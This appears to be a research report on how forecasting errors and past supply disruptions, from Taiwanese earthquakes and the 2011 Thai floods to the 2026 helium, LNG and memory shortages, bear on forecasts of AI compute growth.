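Even estimates of current data center energy use are uncertain. *How much energy do data centers use?* describes a review of 258 published estimates. The reviewers thought only two research groups had credible models of worldwide use, and those groups' figures for 2020 were 196 and 400 terawatt-hours (TWh).

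Shehabi, Smith and colleagues corrected the errors of the 1990s and early 2000s, but then missed a new technology, as EIA had missed shale. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2016), they projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than in 2014. In the next edition, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), they estimated that data centres had already used 76 TWh in 2018 and reached 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Servers with AI chips account for much of the increase.

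The 2024 report gives a figure of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, depending mainly on how many AI chips companies buy and how hard they run them. That would mean growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023. Other forecasters have since raised their figures. In December 2025 BloombergNEF, a research company, projected that American data centres would need 106 gigawatts in 2035, 36% more than it had projected that April. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds up utilities' forecasts, found that the growth in peak demand they expected over the next five years rose from about 24 gigawatts in 2022 to 166 in 2025. Data centres made up roughly 90 of the 166 gigawatts, but market analysts expected them to add only about 65.

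Duplicate requests explain part of the difference. A developer who wants one data centre may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever power is available first, and each utility may include the project in its forecast. When AEP Ohio, a utility, began charging data centres for most of the capacity they reserved, whether or not they used it, its pending requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. In January 2026 PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, lowered its forecast for the next few years, partly because it had vetted data-centre projects more strictly.

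After the 1970s, utilities have good reason to ask for payment up front. Duplicate connection requests are also a problem for compute forecasters, because Epoch AI relied on utilities' growth forecasts when it estimated how much power AI could have in 2030. An inflated queue makes future supply look more plentiful than it is. AI's power use has so far grown faster than Epoch AI expected, so the duplicates matter more for forecasts of the late 2020s, when sites without a connection will run out of alternatives.

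### Ranges built from past errors

Energy forecasters were also overconfident. Craig and colleagues reproduce a government chart of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and actual energy use in 2000 lies at the very bottom of it. EIA publishes high and low scenarios around its reference case, but according to Kaack and colleagues, only 14% of outcomes between 2003 and 2014 fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. EIA doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios, but a reader who treated them as the plausible range would usually have found the outcome outside it.

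Kaack and colleagues propose building the range from EIA's past errors. They calculate the standard deviation of all the errors at a given horizon, such as five years ahead, and draw a bell curve of that width around the new projection. For prices, they use the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, because a price can rise tenfold but can't fall by more than 100%. They fitted the method to data up to 2002 and scored it on later editions, using a measure on which a narrow range does well only if the outcome falls where the forecast put most of the probability. The bell curve beat EIA's scenarios on all 18 quantities. The method needs no list of possible shocks, because the past errors already include the effects of past shocks.

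The method does require a long record, and EIA's covers more than 30 years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer an alternative for technologies with short records. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the latest cost at that rate for τ years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, each with variance K², which adds K²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, with variance K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year. After τ years it has grown τ-fold, which adds K²τ²/m to the variance. Together:

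forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the six most recent years of data, making more than 6,000 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. They corrected for this by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next year. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well, but estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gave only 0.25, so the size of this correction is uncertain.

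Their data include 37 years of prices for DRAM, the computer memory that is stacked to make HBM. The price per bit fell by 0.45 a year in log terms, or 36%, and K was 0.38. With m = 36 yearly changes, the variance of the five-year forecast is 0.38² × (5 + 25/36) = 0.82, so the standard deviation is 0.91. The median forecast is a fall of 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 in the log price, or 9.5 times as much memory per dollar. The 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median.

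| Years ahead | Memory per dollar, median | 90% range, independent shocks | 90% range, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6x | 0.8x to 3.0x | 0.8x to 3.0x |
| 5 | 9.5x | 2.1x to 42x | 1.3x to 67x |
| 10 | 90x | 10x to 840x | 4.5x to 1,800x |

Even in a technology that improved this quickly, the price had about a one in eight chance of rising in any given year. Five years ahead, one standard deviation equaled two years of normal progress, or 2.6 years with θ = 0.63. The medians are too optimistic for today because DRAM prices have fallen much more slowly since about 2010. The formula assumes that μ and K stay constant, which isn't true in a lasting slowdown.

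Unexpectedly high memory prices would do limited damage to AI as long as memory remains available. Suppose memory makes up $4,000 of a $40,000 AI chip on the median path, but prices instead follow the unfavorable end of the 90% range for independent shocks. After five years, memory would cost about 4.5 times as much as on the median path. If Nvidia passed on the full increase, the chip would cost 34% more and a fixed budget would buy about a quarter less compute. This would delay a developer whose compute grows 4x a year by under three months.

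AI chips probably have a smaller K than DRAM. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, with K close to 0.02 + 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Dean projects that the cost of owning an H100-equivalent will fall by 0.30 a year in log terms, which suggests a K of about 0.25. If he had ten years of data, the 90% range two years ahead would be a factor of two either way, so his $15,000 for 2027 would become $7,000 to $30,000.

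### What carries over to compute

The best support this work gives to worries about supply shocks is Farmer and Lafond's finding that a random walk forecasts costs better than a fixed trend line, especially a few years ahead. Under a random walk, a shock has a permanent effect instead of wearing off as costs return to the trend. With θ = 0.63, the shock even grows, so a 10% setback this year becomes about 16% next year. This suggests that after a halt, chip suppliers would pick up where they left off rather than catch up with the old trend. The evidence is indirect, since the data are mostly costs rather than quantities, and yearly averaging can itself create some of the pattern.

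A production halt could also slow the fall in costs, because under Wright's law, which Way and colleagues use, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. But forecasters can't use the law as an independent check on an ordinary time trend. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that when one method is badly wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

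Some compute forecasts leave out the accumulated shocks that the random walk includes. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Over five years, that interval puts the largest runs within a factor of about 1.7 of the central projection. But it covers only uncertainty about the average growth rate, the τ²/m part of the formula. With 14 years of data and a five-year horizon, that part is 25/14 = 1.8, while the accumulated shocks contribute 5. Including both makes the range about 1.9 times as wide in log terms, or a factor of nearly three. At 4.1x a year, the uncertainty about when a run of a given size arrives grows from about five months either way to about nine. These wider ranges are rough and probably still too narrow, because Epoch AI fitted a line through many individual models, which gives a narrower interval than yearly changes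 would.

The delay is only a few months because compute grows so fast. At the 3.6% annual growth that forecasters expected before 1973, a 20% shortfall in energy use would have set the trend back by more than six years. For a developer whose compute grows 4x a year, the same shortfall is a delay of about two months. A compute forecaster can therefore miss by a much larger percentage than EIA usually did and still get the date nearly right, provided growth doesn't slow permanently, as electricity growth did in the 1970s.

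Other parts of the energy record apply poorly to compute. Kaack and colleagues had three decades of errors from one institution, whereas compute forecasters have published detailed supply projections for only a few years, and nobody can yet score a five-year forecast made in 2025. Energy shocks also worked mainly through prices, while a buyer of HBM or advanced packaging may find none for sale. Errors in energy price forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a shortage would remove.

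Past forecast errors also reflect the risk of a shock only if something similar happened during the period they come from. EIA's record spans the aftermath of the oil embargoes, a financial crisis and a pandemic. The chip industry has had fires, earthquakes and floods, but no war has yet closed the factories that make most of its advanced chips.

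## What past disruptions did to chip production

Since the late 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers have lost production to earthquakes, floods, fire, frost and war. Most of these shocks reduced output by days or weeks and had no visible effect on the growth of computing power. The Thai floods of 2011, which disrupted production of hard disk drives rather than chips, had the most lasting effect on prices.

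| Event | Capacity lost | Time to recover | Effect on output | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Fabs at Hsinchu, for lack of power | 8 days to reach 90% (TSMC) | About a week's production | Memory rose briefly |
| Japanese earthquake, March 2011 | Renesas's Naka fab; a large silicon wafer plant | 3 to 6 months | Carmakers ran short of chips | Memory rose briefly |
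| Thai floods, October 2011 | 60% of Western Digital's drive capacity, plus parts makers | About 9 months | World drive shipments down about 30% for a quarter | Average drive up 29%, and two years to return |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs in Austin | 6 weeks to 4 months | 71,000 wafers at Samsung | Added to a general rise |
| Renesas fire, March 2021 | One production line at Naka | 3 months | Roughly two months' output of the line | Added to a general rise |
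| Taiwan drought, 2021 | None | Ended with the summer rains | No reported loss | None |
| Pandemic shortage, 2020–2022 | None, but demand outran capacity | About two years | Chip output rose, car output fell by millions | Contract chipmakers charged 10% to 20% more |
| Loss of Ukrainian neon, March 2022 | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | Months | No reported loss of chips | Neon up more than tenfold |
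| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Up to 30% of TSMC's tools after 10 hours | Days | Mostly made up within the quarter | Memory makers paused price quotes |
| Spruce Pine flood, September 2024 | Mines with most of the world's purest quartz | 2 to 3 weeks | No reported loss of chips | Little change |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Wafers in production | Days | Loss equal to 0.6% of a quarter's revenue | None reported |

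### Earthquakes in Taiwan

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 stopped the fabs at Hsinchu, then the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, by cutting off their electricity. TSMC (1999) reported that its buildings and its water and power systems survived. Standby generators let it shut its machines down in an orderly way, but it needed full power to restart them. According to Semiconductor Digest, the company had a quarter of its usual supply on the third day and all of it on the fifth. Wafer production was 20% of normal on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth. If output was zero before the fifth day and rose steadily from then to the eighth, TSMC lost about six days' production.

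Its neighbour UMC did slightly worse. Six days after the earthquake, UMC (1999) reported that 90% of its machinery was running and that it expected the power loss to cut that month's revenue by about 25%, or a week's worth. It had to scrap fewer than 10% of the wafers in production. The scrap rate matters because an advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, so scrapping it can waste far more work than a week's stoppage would delay.

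Losing six days of chip deliveries would delay AI very little. In the earlier example of a stock that grows 2.5x a year, the loss would leave the stock 1% smaller at the end of the year than it would have been, a delay of about four days.

By 2024 TSMC could recover much faster. The magnitude 7.4 earthquake of 3 April did not cut power, and DIGITIMES reported that more than 70% of TSMC's equipment was running again within 10 hours. The company put its loss after insurance at NT$3 billion ($92 million). It had forecast revenue of $19.6 to $20.4 billion for the second quarter. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024) reports revenue of $20.8 billion, with wafer shipments up 3.1% from the previous quarter.

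The January 2025 earthquake was weaker than the 2024 one, at magnitude 6.4, but cost TSMC more. TSMC (2025) estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, and moved its revenue forecast towards the bottom of its range of $25 to $25.8 billion. The fabs suffered no structural damage, but the main shock and aftershocks ruined wafers in production. Location probably explains much of the difference. The 2024 earthquake struck off the mountainous east coast, far from most fabs, while the 2025 one hit the south, where TSMC makes the 4-nanometre processors for Nvidia's AI chips. Faults near the southern fabs are therefore a better guide to the risk to AI than the island's earthquake record as a whole.

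Another earthquake, on 27 December 2025, caused brief stoppages in northern Taiwan. TrendForce (*Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*, 2025) judged the effect on output negligible because the fabs had spare capacity and stocks.

### Months of lost output in Japan and Texas

Chip plants take far longer to recover from physical damage than from a power cut. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan closed the Naka fab of Renesas, one of the main suppliers of the small control chips in cars. Renesas restarted production in June but did not restore supply to its earlier level until around the end of September. Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant, which made roughly a fifth of the world's large silicon wafers, also took until the summer to recover. Chipmakers got by on wafers they had in stock, but carmakers around the world had to cut production because they lacked a few cheap parts.

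Ten years later, on 19 March 2021, a fire started in a plating machine on one of the production lines at the same site and destroyed or damaged about two dozen other machines. Renesas resumed production within a month and regained full capacity on 24 June. This took half as long as in 2011, when Renesas also had to repair a building and compete with the rest of northern Japan for contractors.

The fire came while fabs in Austin, Texas, were still recovering from a freeze in February, when the city's utility had cut their power. Unlike TSMC in 1999, the fabs took weeks or months to get back to normal. Samsung was near full production at the end of March, having lost about 71,000 wafers, and Infineon did not reach its old output until June. In Taiwan, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland and rationed water to some factories because of the worst drought in more than half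 a century. TSMC brought in water by lorry and reported no loss of production. The burden fell on farmers, much as Epoch AI expects Taiwan to ration electricity to other users before fabs.

All this happened during a shortage that began with changes in demand. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, makers of laptops and phones took the capacity, and the carmakers then wanted it back. A US Commerce Department survey, published in January 2022, found that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' use in 2019 to under 5 days in 2021. Demand was 17% above its 2019 level, and fabs were running at over 90% of capacity. World chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2021, yet carmakers built millions fewer cars than they had planned. Industry-wide totals can therefore mislead forecasters badly, because output can grow quickly while low-priority buyers face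 a quantity shock.

### Neon and quartz

The two materials in the table provide the most direct test of the small-cost-share argument. Chipmakers use neon in the lasers that print all but the finest circuits. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both shut down when Russia invaded in 2022. Neon's price rose more than tenfold, but no major chipmaker reported cutting production. Neon is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so fabs could pay the higher price. They also had stocks, which some had built up after a price spike in 2014. Fabs recycled more gas, and Chinese producers expanded.

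In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Mines there supply most of the very pure quartz that manufacturers use to make crucibles for melting silicon, 80% to 90% by some estimates. The larger producer, Sibelco, restarted about two weeks later. Crucible makers had months of quartz in stock, so the shutdown did not noticeably affect chip production.

Neither case is strong evidence about the effects of a longer interruption. A two-week closure is too short to show what wafer makers would do after the stocks ran out. The neon producers' customers found new sources partly because air contains neon everywhere and steelworks can capture it. Helium, which was in short supply in 2026, is different because producers extract it from a few natural gas fields.

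### Hard drive prices after the Thai floods

Hard drives resemble AI chips in that a few companies made nearly all of them in specialised factories, many of which were close together, and their price had fallen steeply for decades. Before the floods of October 2011, Western Digital, one of the largest makers, had 60% of its drive capacity in Thailand, along with all of its in-house capacity for sliders, the tiny parts that carry the magnetic heads. Water entered all of its Thai factories.

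After the 2011 floods in Thailand, Western Digital's shipments fell from 57.8 million hard drives in the September quarter to 28.5 million in the December quarter. The company estimated that the whole industry shipped 119 million, 32% fewer than in the quarter before. Companies whose plants stayed dry, such as Seagate, ran short of parts. According to CDRinfo, the industry shipped 174 million drives a quarter before the floods, and shipments were 29% below that level in the December quarter and 17% below it in the March quarter. Western Digital told investors that they had recovered to 157 million by the June quarter. The shortfall over the three quarters was about 97 million drives, or seven weeks of normal output. Western Digital spent months restoring its lines, moved some slider production to Malaysia, and budgeted about $650 million in 2012 to repair its capacity and strengthen its supply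 chain.

The average price of a hard drive rose from $51 to $66 in one quarter. Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012) reports that the research firm IHS expected production to recover fully by the third quarter of 2012 but prices to stay high until 2014. Retail prices rose far more at first, with one popular 2-terabyte drive going from $70 to $245 in less than a month. Large buyers fared better, and computer makers' share of Western Digital's revenue rose from 45% to 59% as retailers' share fell. In a similar shortage of AI chips, cloud companies would probably fare better than university labs, as computer makers fared better than shoppers.

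Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, wrote two years after the floods that prices had returned to their old level only in the previous couple of months. But the old level was no longer the old trend. Backblaze gives the cost of a gigabyte as more than $1 million in 1981 and less than $0.05 in 2011. That is a fall of

1 − (0.05 ÷ 1,000,000)^(1/30) = 43% a year

At that rate, two more years should have brought the price down to 0.57² = 0.33 of its pre-flood level, so buyers in late 2013 were paying about three times as much as the trend implied. That factor depends on the 30-year average, which may overstate how fast prices were falling by 2011. The two-year delay doesn't depend on the average, because a price that takes two years to return to its starting point is two years behind whatever the rate of decline was. Prices then resumed falling, but more slowly than before, so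 they never returned to the earlier trend.

Higher costs explain only part of the rise in hard drive prices after the flood. Western Digital's average price rose from $45 in the year to mid-2011 to $62 in the year to mid-2012, while its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 18.8% to 29.2%. By those figures, about $7 of the $17 increase covered higher production costs, which rose partly because the company sold more of the expensive drives for businesses, and about $10 was added gross profit. Its net income more than doubled. In the March 2013 quarter, long after its factories had restarted, Western Digital still had a gross margin of 28%.

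The usual explanation for those margins is reduced competition. Supply Chain HQ's *High hard drive prices to continue* (2012) attributes the persistently high prices to mergers among drive makers. Western Digital had agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business in March 2011, seven months before the flood, so that merger would have happened anyway. It completed the purchase in March 2012, but China's commerce ministry required it to run the Hitachi business as an independent competitor for at least two years, which should have limited the deal's effect on prices.

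Drive technology was also reaching its limits. Western Digital warned investors in 2012 that packing more data onto each disk had become harder, and that continuing to cut costs at its historical rate might become "difficult or unlikely". The long-run decline in prices may have been about to slow even without the flood. The episode is good evidence that prices need not return to their earlier trend after a shock, but weaker evidence that the shock itself changed the trend.

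A two-year stall in chip prices would set AI developers back by much less than two years. Dean expects the cost of an H100-equivalent to fall by 0.30 a year in log terms. If it stayed flat for two years, a chip would cost e^0.6 = 1.8 times what he projected, and a fixed budget would buy 45% less compute. A developer whose compute grows 4x a year would fall behind by log(1.8) ÷ log(4) years, or about five months.

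### How a shock spreads from supplier to customer

A few cases like the 2011 car chip shortage can't establish how far the damage from a disruption usually spreads. Two groups of economists measured it by treating natural disasters as experiments.

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) compares the sales growth of firms that had a supplier in a disaster area with that of firms that had none. It covers 41 major US disasters between 1978 and 2013, each of which caused at least $1 billion of damage and lasted less than 30 days. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified suppliers from the disclosures of listed US companies, which must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They excluded suppliers and customers within 300 miles of each other to avoid counting a customer's own disaster damage.

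Customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points about a year after the disaster, a large drop given that the suppliers in the data provided only about 2.5% of their customers' inputs by cost. Each dollar of sales that a supplier lost was associated with $2.40 of lost sales among its customers. Customers' growth fell by 3 to 5 points when the supplier's products were specialised, by measures such as research spending and patents. When the products were easy to replace, growth fell by about 2 points or less, which was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

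Sales also did not rebound. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured growth against the same quarter of the previous year, so a firm that returned to its old path would show unusually fast growth a year after its dip, but on average they found none. That fits the less favourable row in the earlier table of delays, in which suppliers restart from where they stopped and never catch up, although noise in the data could hide a rebound of a percentage point or so.

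Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the 2011 Japanese earthquake using a credit agency's records of about 750,000 firms and their trading partners. They sorted firms outside the disaster area by how many links separated them from a firm inside it, and compared them with firms at least five links away. In the year after the earthquake, direct customers of firms in the disaster area grew 3.8 percentage points more slowly, and direct suppliers 3.1 points more slowly. Customers' customers grew 2.8 points more slowly, and suppliers' suppliers 2.1 points. Firms inside the disaster area grew about 3.3 points more slowly than the rest of the country, roughly the same slowdown as among their direct customers.

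A power shortage could have produced the same pattern, since the disaster shut down nuclear and conventional power stations. Carvalho and colleagues tested this by looking at firms in western Japan. The blackouts stayed in the east because the eastern grid runs at 50 hertz and the western grid at 60, and little electricity can pass between them. Western firms with suppliers or customers in the disaster area still suffered. When the economists replaced the real trading links with random ones, the effect disappeared.

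The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output, and their slower growth alone would have cut national growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Carvalho and colleagues used a model fitted to the firm data to estimate the full effect at 0.47 points. In the model, the effect would have been 0.21 points without trade between the disaster area and the rest of the country, so supply chains more than doubled the damage. Japan's industrial production was down 13.4% in April 2011 but returned to its earlier growth rate within a year.

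They also combined the model with official maps of earthquake risk in the Tokai region, a manufacturing centre. They found a more than 50% chance over 30 years of an earthquake that cuts growth by about half a percentage point, and a more than 10% chance of one that could cut it by as much as 2.2 points. Compute forecasters could do the same for the fabs of southern Taiwan. A hazard map already exists, and TSMC's reports since 1999 would help them estimate how much output is lost at each level of shaking.

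Both studies cover ordinary firms, most of which have several suppliers. An AI chip depends on one company for its processor and three for its memory, so the relevant results are those for specialised inputs, and even these may understate the effect of a disruption.

### Why some shocks ended quickly

Inventories explain most of the difference between a shock that buyers noticed and one they didn't. After the April 2024 earthquake, Micron's plant at Taoyuan reportedly scrapped more than 60% of its wafers in progress. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix all stopped quoting memory prices, although Samsung and SK Hynix make no DRAM in Taiwan. Yet AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2* describes an industry with ample inventories of ordinary memory and weak demand. In December 2020, a power cut at Micron's Taiwanese plant and a magnitude 6.7 earthquake came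 within days of each other while memory was getting scarce. Lee's *Power Outage and Even Earthquake... Will the Semiconductor Super Cycle Come?* reports that the industry took them as signs of a long boom in prices. The physical damage was modest in both cases, and market conditions determined whether it mattered.

Spare capacity also helps chipmakers recover from disruptions. TSMC could make up most of its lost output within the quarter in 2024 because some of its lines were running below full capacity. In 2021 the industry had lost all its usual buffers, so the effects of separate accidents in Texas and Japan added up, though it might have absorbed either one in 2019.

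Replacing a supplier can take longer than repairing its plant. Carmakers test a chip for months before approving it, and many of their chips come from a single approved plant, which is why an outage on one Renesas line could stop car assembly on other continents. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has the same problem. Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, took more than a year to get one generation of its HBM through Nvidia's tests. If an accident stopped SK Hynix's lines, an equally good factory would help only if Nvidia had already approved its product.

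By these criteria, AI hardware is vulnerable because high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging had so little spare capacity in 2025. An earthquake like the one that cost TSMC half a day's revenue in 2024 could deprive AI companies of several weeks of packaging output if it damaged a key packaging plant.

### No long loss of leading-edge capacity

In this record, the longest halt at a group of leading fabs lasted about a week, in 1999. The stoppages that lasted for months were at older plants making cheaper chips. The largest loss of world output was about 30% of hard drives, and it eased within three quarters. Repair crews could also rely on working toolmakers and rival factories elsewhere. A conflict that closed Taiwan's fabs would remove around 90% of advanced capacity and might last for years, so its effects can't be estimated by scaling up those of past disruptions.

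The world has not lost most leading-edge chip capacity for six months or more since 1999, but that is only weak evidence that such a loss is unlikely. If the chance had been 2% a year, 27 years without a loss would have been more likely than not. Even at 10% a year, the chance of 27 years without one would have been about 1 in 17. Over the five years from 2026 to 2030, those rates imply risks of about 10% and 41%. The useful part of the record is also shorter than 27 years, because TSMC came to dominate the most advanced chips only in the late 2010s.

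## The supply shocks of 2026

In 2026 several inputs became scarce at once and stayed scarce for months, whereas most earlier disruptions hit one input for a few weeks. War cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, memory cost several times as much as a year earlier, and sites with enough power for new data centres were hard to find. Even so, sales of AI chips grew at roughly the same rate as in the previous two years.

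### Nine months of disruption in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, nearly stopped. On 28 February Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar extracts helium from natural gas and liquefies the gas for export. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, the state company QatarEnergy halted production there two days later and declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from its contracts. The company estimated that attacks had damaged 17% of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) export capacity and that full recovery would take three to five years, according to TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026).

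The rest of the plant could have restarted much sooner if ships had been able to leave. On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire that would reopen the strait, but traffic did not return to normal. In June a source told Reuters that QatarEnergy could bring its undamaged units back to full output within a month (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). In early July an attack on one of QatarEnergy's tankers stopped the company's shipments for more than three weeks (gCaptain, *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks*, 2026).

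Ship trackers saw no Qatari LNG pass through the Strait of Hormuz in August, though some tankers may have crossed with their transponders off (Asian Oil and Gas, *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits*, 2026). By late September traffic was at its highest in more than two months (gCaptain, *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites*, 2026). QatarEnergy still extended its force majeure, and many shipments to Asia and Europe stayed suspended into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026).

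Gulf oil shipments recovered faster than Qatar's LNG exports. In October, Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026) reported that energy prices were still high because of the lost gas supply. On 8 December, Euronews' *QatarEnergy steps up US LNG purchases amid Hormuz crisis* (2026) reported that the company was buying more US LNG.

The June estimate may well have been right about the plant, but using it to date the end of the shock would have placed that end at least five months too early. That is a serious error in a compute forecast, because the delay from a production halt depends more on how long the halt lasts than on how much output it cuts.

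### Why American gas stayed cheap

By April the closure had raised gas prices by about 70% in Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI, while American prices had hardly moved. The United States produces more gas than it uses, but its export terminals were already full before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid up American prices. This protected most AI data centres from the price rise, because they are in the United States. The protection will weaken if the country builds more export terminals.

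Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, so their fabs were more exposed. Even the full 70% rise would have cut TSMC's operating margin by only about two percentage points. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could almost quadruple Europe's gas price from its pre-war level. If TSMC's power costs rose that much, it would still be very profitable. A physical shortage of gas was the greater danger, but Taiwan's government said a major LNG exporter had promised to meet the island's needs.

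The war also damaged computing directly. Iran struck Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf, causing outages at Amazon's, and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, and thought the loss of Gulf investment could matter more. That investment was tens of billions of dollars a year, a small part of total AI capital spending. In August, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

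### How chipmakers kept their helium

Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. Chip fabs use helium to cool wafers and lithography machines and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and it has no good substitute for most of these uses. Spot prices rose 40% to 100% within weeks of the attack, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026). Analysts warned that the price could reach $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, up from about $500 before the war.

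South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan's exposure is less clear. Early press reports put Qatar's share at about 30%, but *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) put its share of Taiwan's rare gas imports at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years before. The two figures may cover different categories of gas, but if the higher one is close to right, Taiwan's fabs began the war far more dependent on Qatar than most observers thought.

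Fabs got through the first months on stockpiled helium. TSMC had more than two months' supply, and South Korean officials said in April that the country had about four months' worth of chip-grade helium. Stocks could not last much longer than that, because liquid helium slowly warms and escapes. Suppliers usually have to deliver it within 45 days, and about 200 of the special containers that carry it were stuck near the strait.

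Chipmakers also reduced how much helium they had to buy. TSMC's leading fabs recover 80% to 90% of the helium they use. Raising recovery from 80% to 90% would halve a fab's purchases, since it would replace a tenth of its helium instead of a fifth. Samsung had started recycling on only some of its lines, and expected to cut its total use by about 18.6% by extending the system to all of them.

The longer-term solution was to buy helium elsewhere. Samsung and SK Hynix accepted higher prices and signed new long-term contracts with the gas companies Linde and Air Products, which get most of their helium from the United States. By July, despite a temporary Chinese ban on helium exports, the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*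 (Wang, 2026). Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to *China moves to build helium reserve* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

In October the US government classed helium as a critical material (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). In November about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*). By then the April stocks would have run out several times over if nobody had replaced them, so chipmakers must have been getting helium that would otherwise have gone to other users.

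### How the helium predictions turned out

Helium consultants gave the gloomiest forecasts in March. Phil Kornbluth, who runs a helium consultancy, called it "highly unlikely" that any Qatari production would resume within six weeks, and he was right about the length of the disruption. He also expected suppliers to cut supplies to other industries before chipmakers. Richard Brook of the consultancy Garrison Ventures said that chipmakers could store only about six weeks' worth of helium. Tom's Hardware combined these warnings and predicted that the shortage would affect fabs within weeks.

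Dan Hutcheson of the research company TechInsights disagreed, predicting in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026) that the loss would be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. He looked at nine earlier disasters, including one that destroyed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material, and found that chip sales over the following year averaged slightly above their five-year moving average.

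That comparison makes lasting damage look smaller than it is. A five-year average centred on a given month includes the two and a half years after it, so a lasting loss lowers the average too. If a disaster permanently cut sales by 10%, Hutcheson's method would show a drop of only about 4% in the first year. But he found no drop at all, so the nine disasters are unlikely to have caused large losses on average.

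*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reported no measurable effect on chip sales or production ten weeks into the war. TSMC expected no near-term effect on its operations. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, expected to lose about half a percentage point of margin each quarter for the rest of the year. That loss is about what one would expect from a 40% to 100% rise in the price of helium, which makes up slightly less than 1% of wafer costs.

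Ten weeks was too soon to conclude that chip supply had held up, because a fab that started fewer wafers in March would not have shipped fewer chips until June. The figures for later quarters, discussed below, support Hutcheson more strongly. Kornbluth was right about the supply of helium and Hutcheson about the supply of chips, which was possible because helium buyers other than chipmakers went short.

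### A memory shortage that the war did not cause

Memory was scarce before the war began because AI companies wanted far more of it than manufacturers had planned for. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both ordinary memory and HBM. They control 95% of the supply and need new plants to expand much, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Samsung was reportedly raising its DRAM prices by about 20% in the last quarter of 2026, its fourth quarterly rise in a row, with the largest increases in HBM and server memory, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026).

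According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint estimated that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter rose 369% from a year earlier, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier (4.69 / 1.04), partly because expensive products such as HBM made up a larger share of sales.

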